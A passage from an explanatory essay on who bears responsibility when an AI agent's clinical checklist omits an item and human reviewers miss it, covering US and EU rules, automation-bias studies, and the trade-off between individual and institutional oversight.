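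Assembly member Bonta, the bill's author, supported it with a 2023 study in which advice from a biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. She concluded that having a human in the loop does not solve every problem. The study also shows why the wording about "reasonable steps" matters. If the wording means only that clinicians may disagree with the software, it may not prevent such errors, because the clinicians in the study presumably had that freedom already. Clinicians would have a better chance of using that freedom if the hospital also gave them time and access to the sources.

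### Who answers for the missing item

| Rule | Does it cover the checklist? | Who has the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| FDA decision support guidance | Possibly exempt as a reminder; part of a device inside the agent | Manufacturer |
| Change control plan | Only inside an authorised device | Manufacturer |
| EU Article 14 | Only inside a high-risk system | Provider, with some measures left to the hospital |
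| AB 3030 | No, only messages to patients | Hospital or practice |
| AB 1979 | If it is part of software that informs care | Hospital or practice |

None of these rules specifically addresses the radiologist who corrected the list, but general professional standards may still apply. The Medical Board of California notes that only a licensed person may practise medicine and that physicians must treat patients with the care that reasonably careful physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances.

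The radiologist who signed the report is the easiest person to hold to that standard, because they interpreted the patient's scan and the tumour was visible on it, regardless of what the checklist left out. It is less clear how a duty towards "their patients" would apply to the radiologist who corrected the list, who never treated the patient. The hospital could also be held responsible for adopting the list after a single review.

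When doctors are judged by what careful colleagues would do, detection rates are relevant to blame. Most doctors in the message experiment missed each error, so a doctor accused of missing one could argue that colleagues would have done the same. A medical board could reply that most of those colleagues were not careful enough. The experiment can show how commonly doctors miss errors, but this does not establish how much care a prudent doctor owes a patient.

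### Blame and the incentive to look

Critics object that such rules can blame someone who had little chance of catching the error. In the earlier nine-item example, almost one checklist in three still contained an error after review, so a missed error is weak evidence that the reviewer was careless. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

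Blaming the reviewer can also leave the cause of the error uncorrected. If the hospital disciplines the radiologist who signed the report but never examines the checklist, the agent will also fail to check the next patient's bones.

A reviewer who isn't accountable for a dull document has little reason to spend an hour on it. Someone whose name will be on a checklist may look up the guideline, ask for a colleague's opinion or refuse to approve the checklist. Doctors in the live pilots were more reluctant to send drafts unedited, which fits this argument, though responsibility is only one possible explanation.

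Responsibility should help most where extra effort would reveal the error. A radiologist who worries about a wrong size limit can check it in two minutes. Responsibility helps much less when nobody in the department has been trained to notice an omission, or when the doctor has no time to open the record. It can also distort the review. If radiologists are blamed for missing items but never for unnecessary ones, the safe choice for them is to keep adding items, and a longer list gives the agent more chances to report something false.

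One alternative is to make the institution justify its use of human review. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes Green's proposal to replace reliance on individual overseers with institutional oversight, in which an organisation must justify and evaluate an AI system and submit it to democratic approval. A hospital could apply the justification and evaluation requirements to a checklist by testing its review with planted errors before adopting the list. The radiologist would still be responsible for reviewing the list carefully. The hospital would be mainly responsible for the missing bones if it allowed ten minutes for the review and supplied no guideline, but the radiologist would be mainly responsible if the hospital set aside an afternoon and they approved the list unread.
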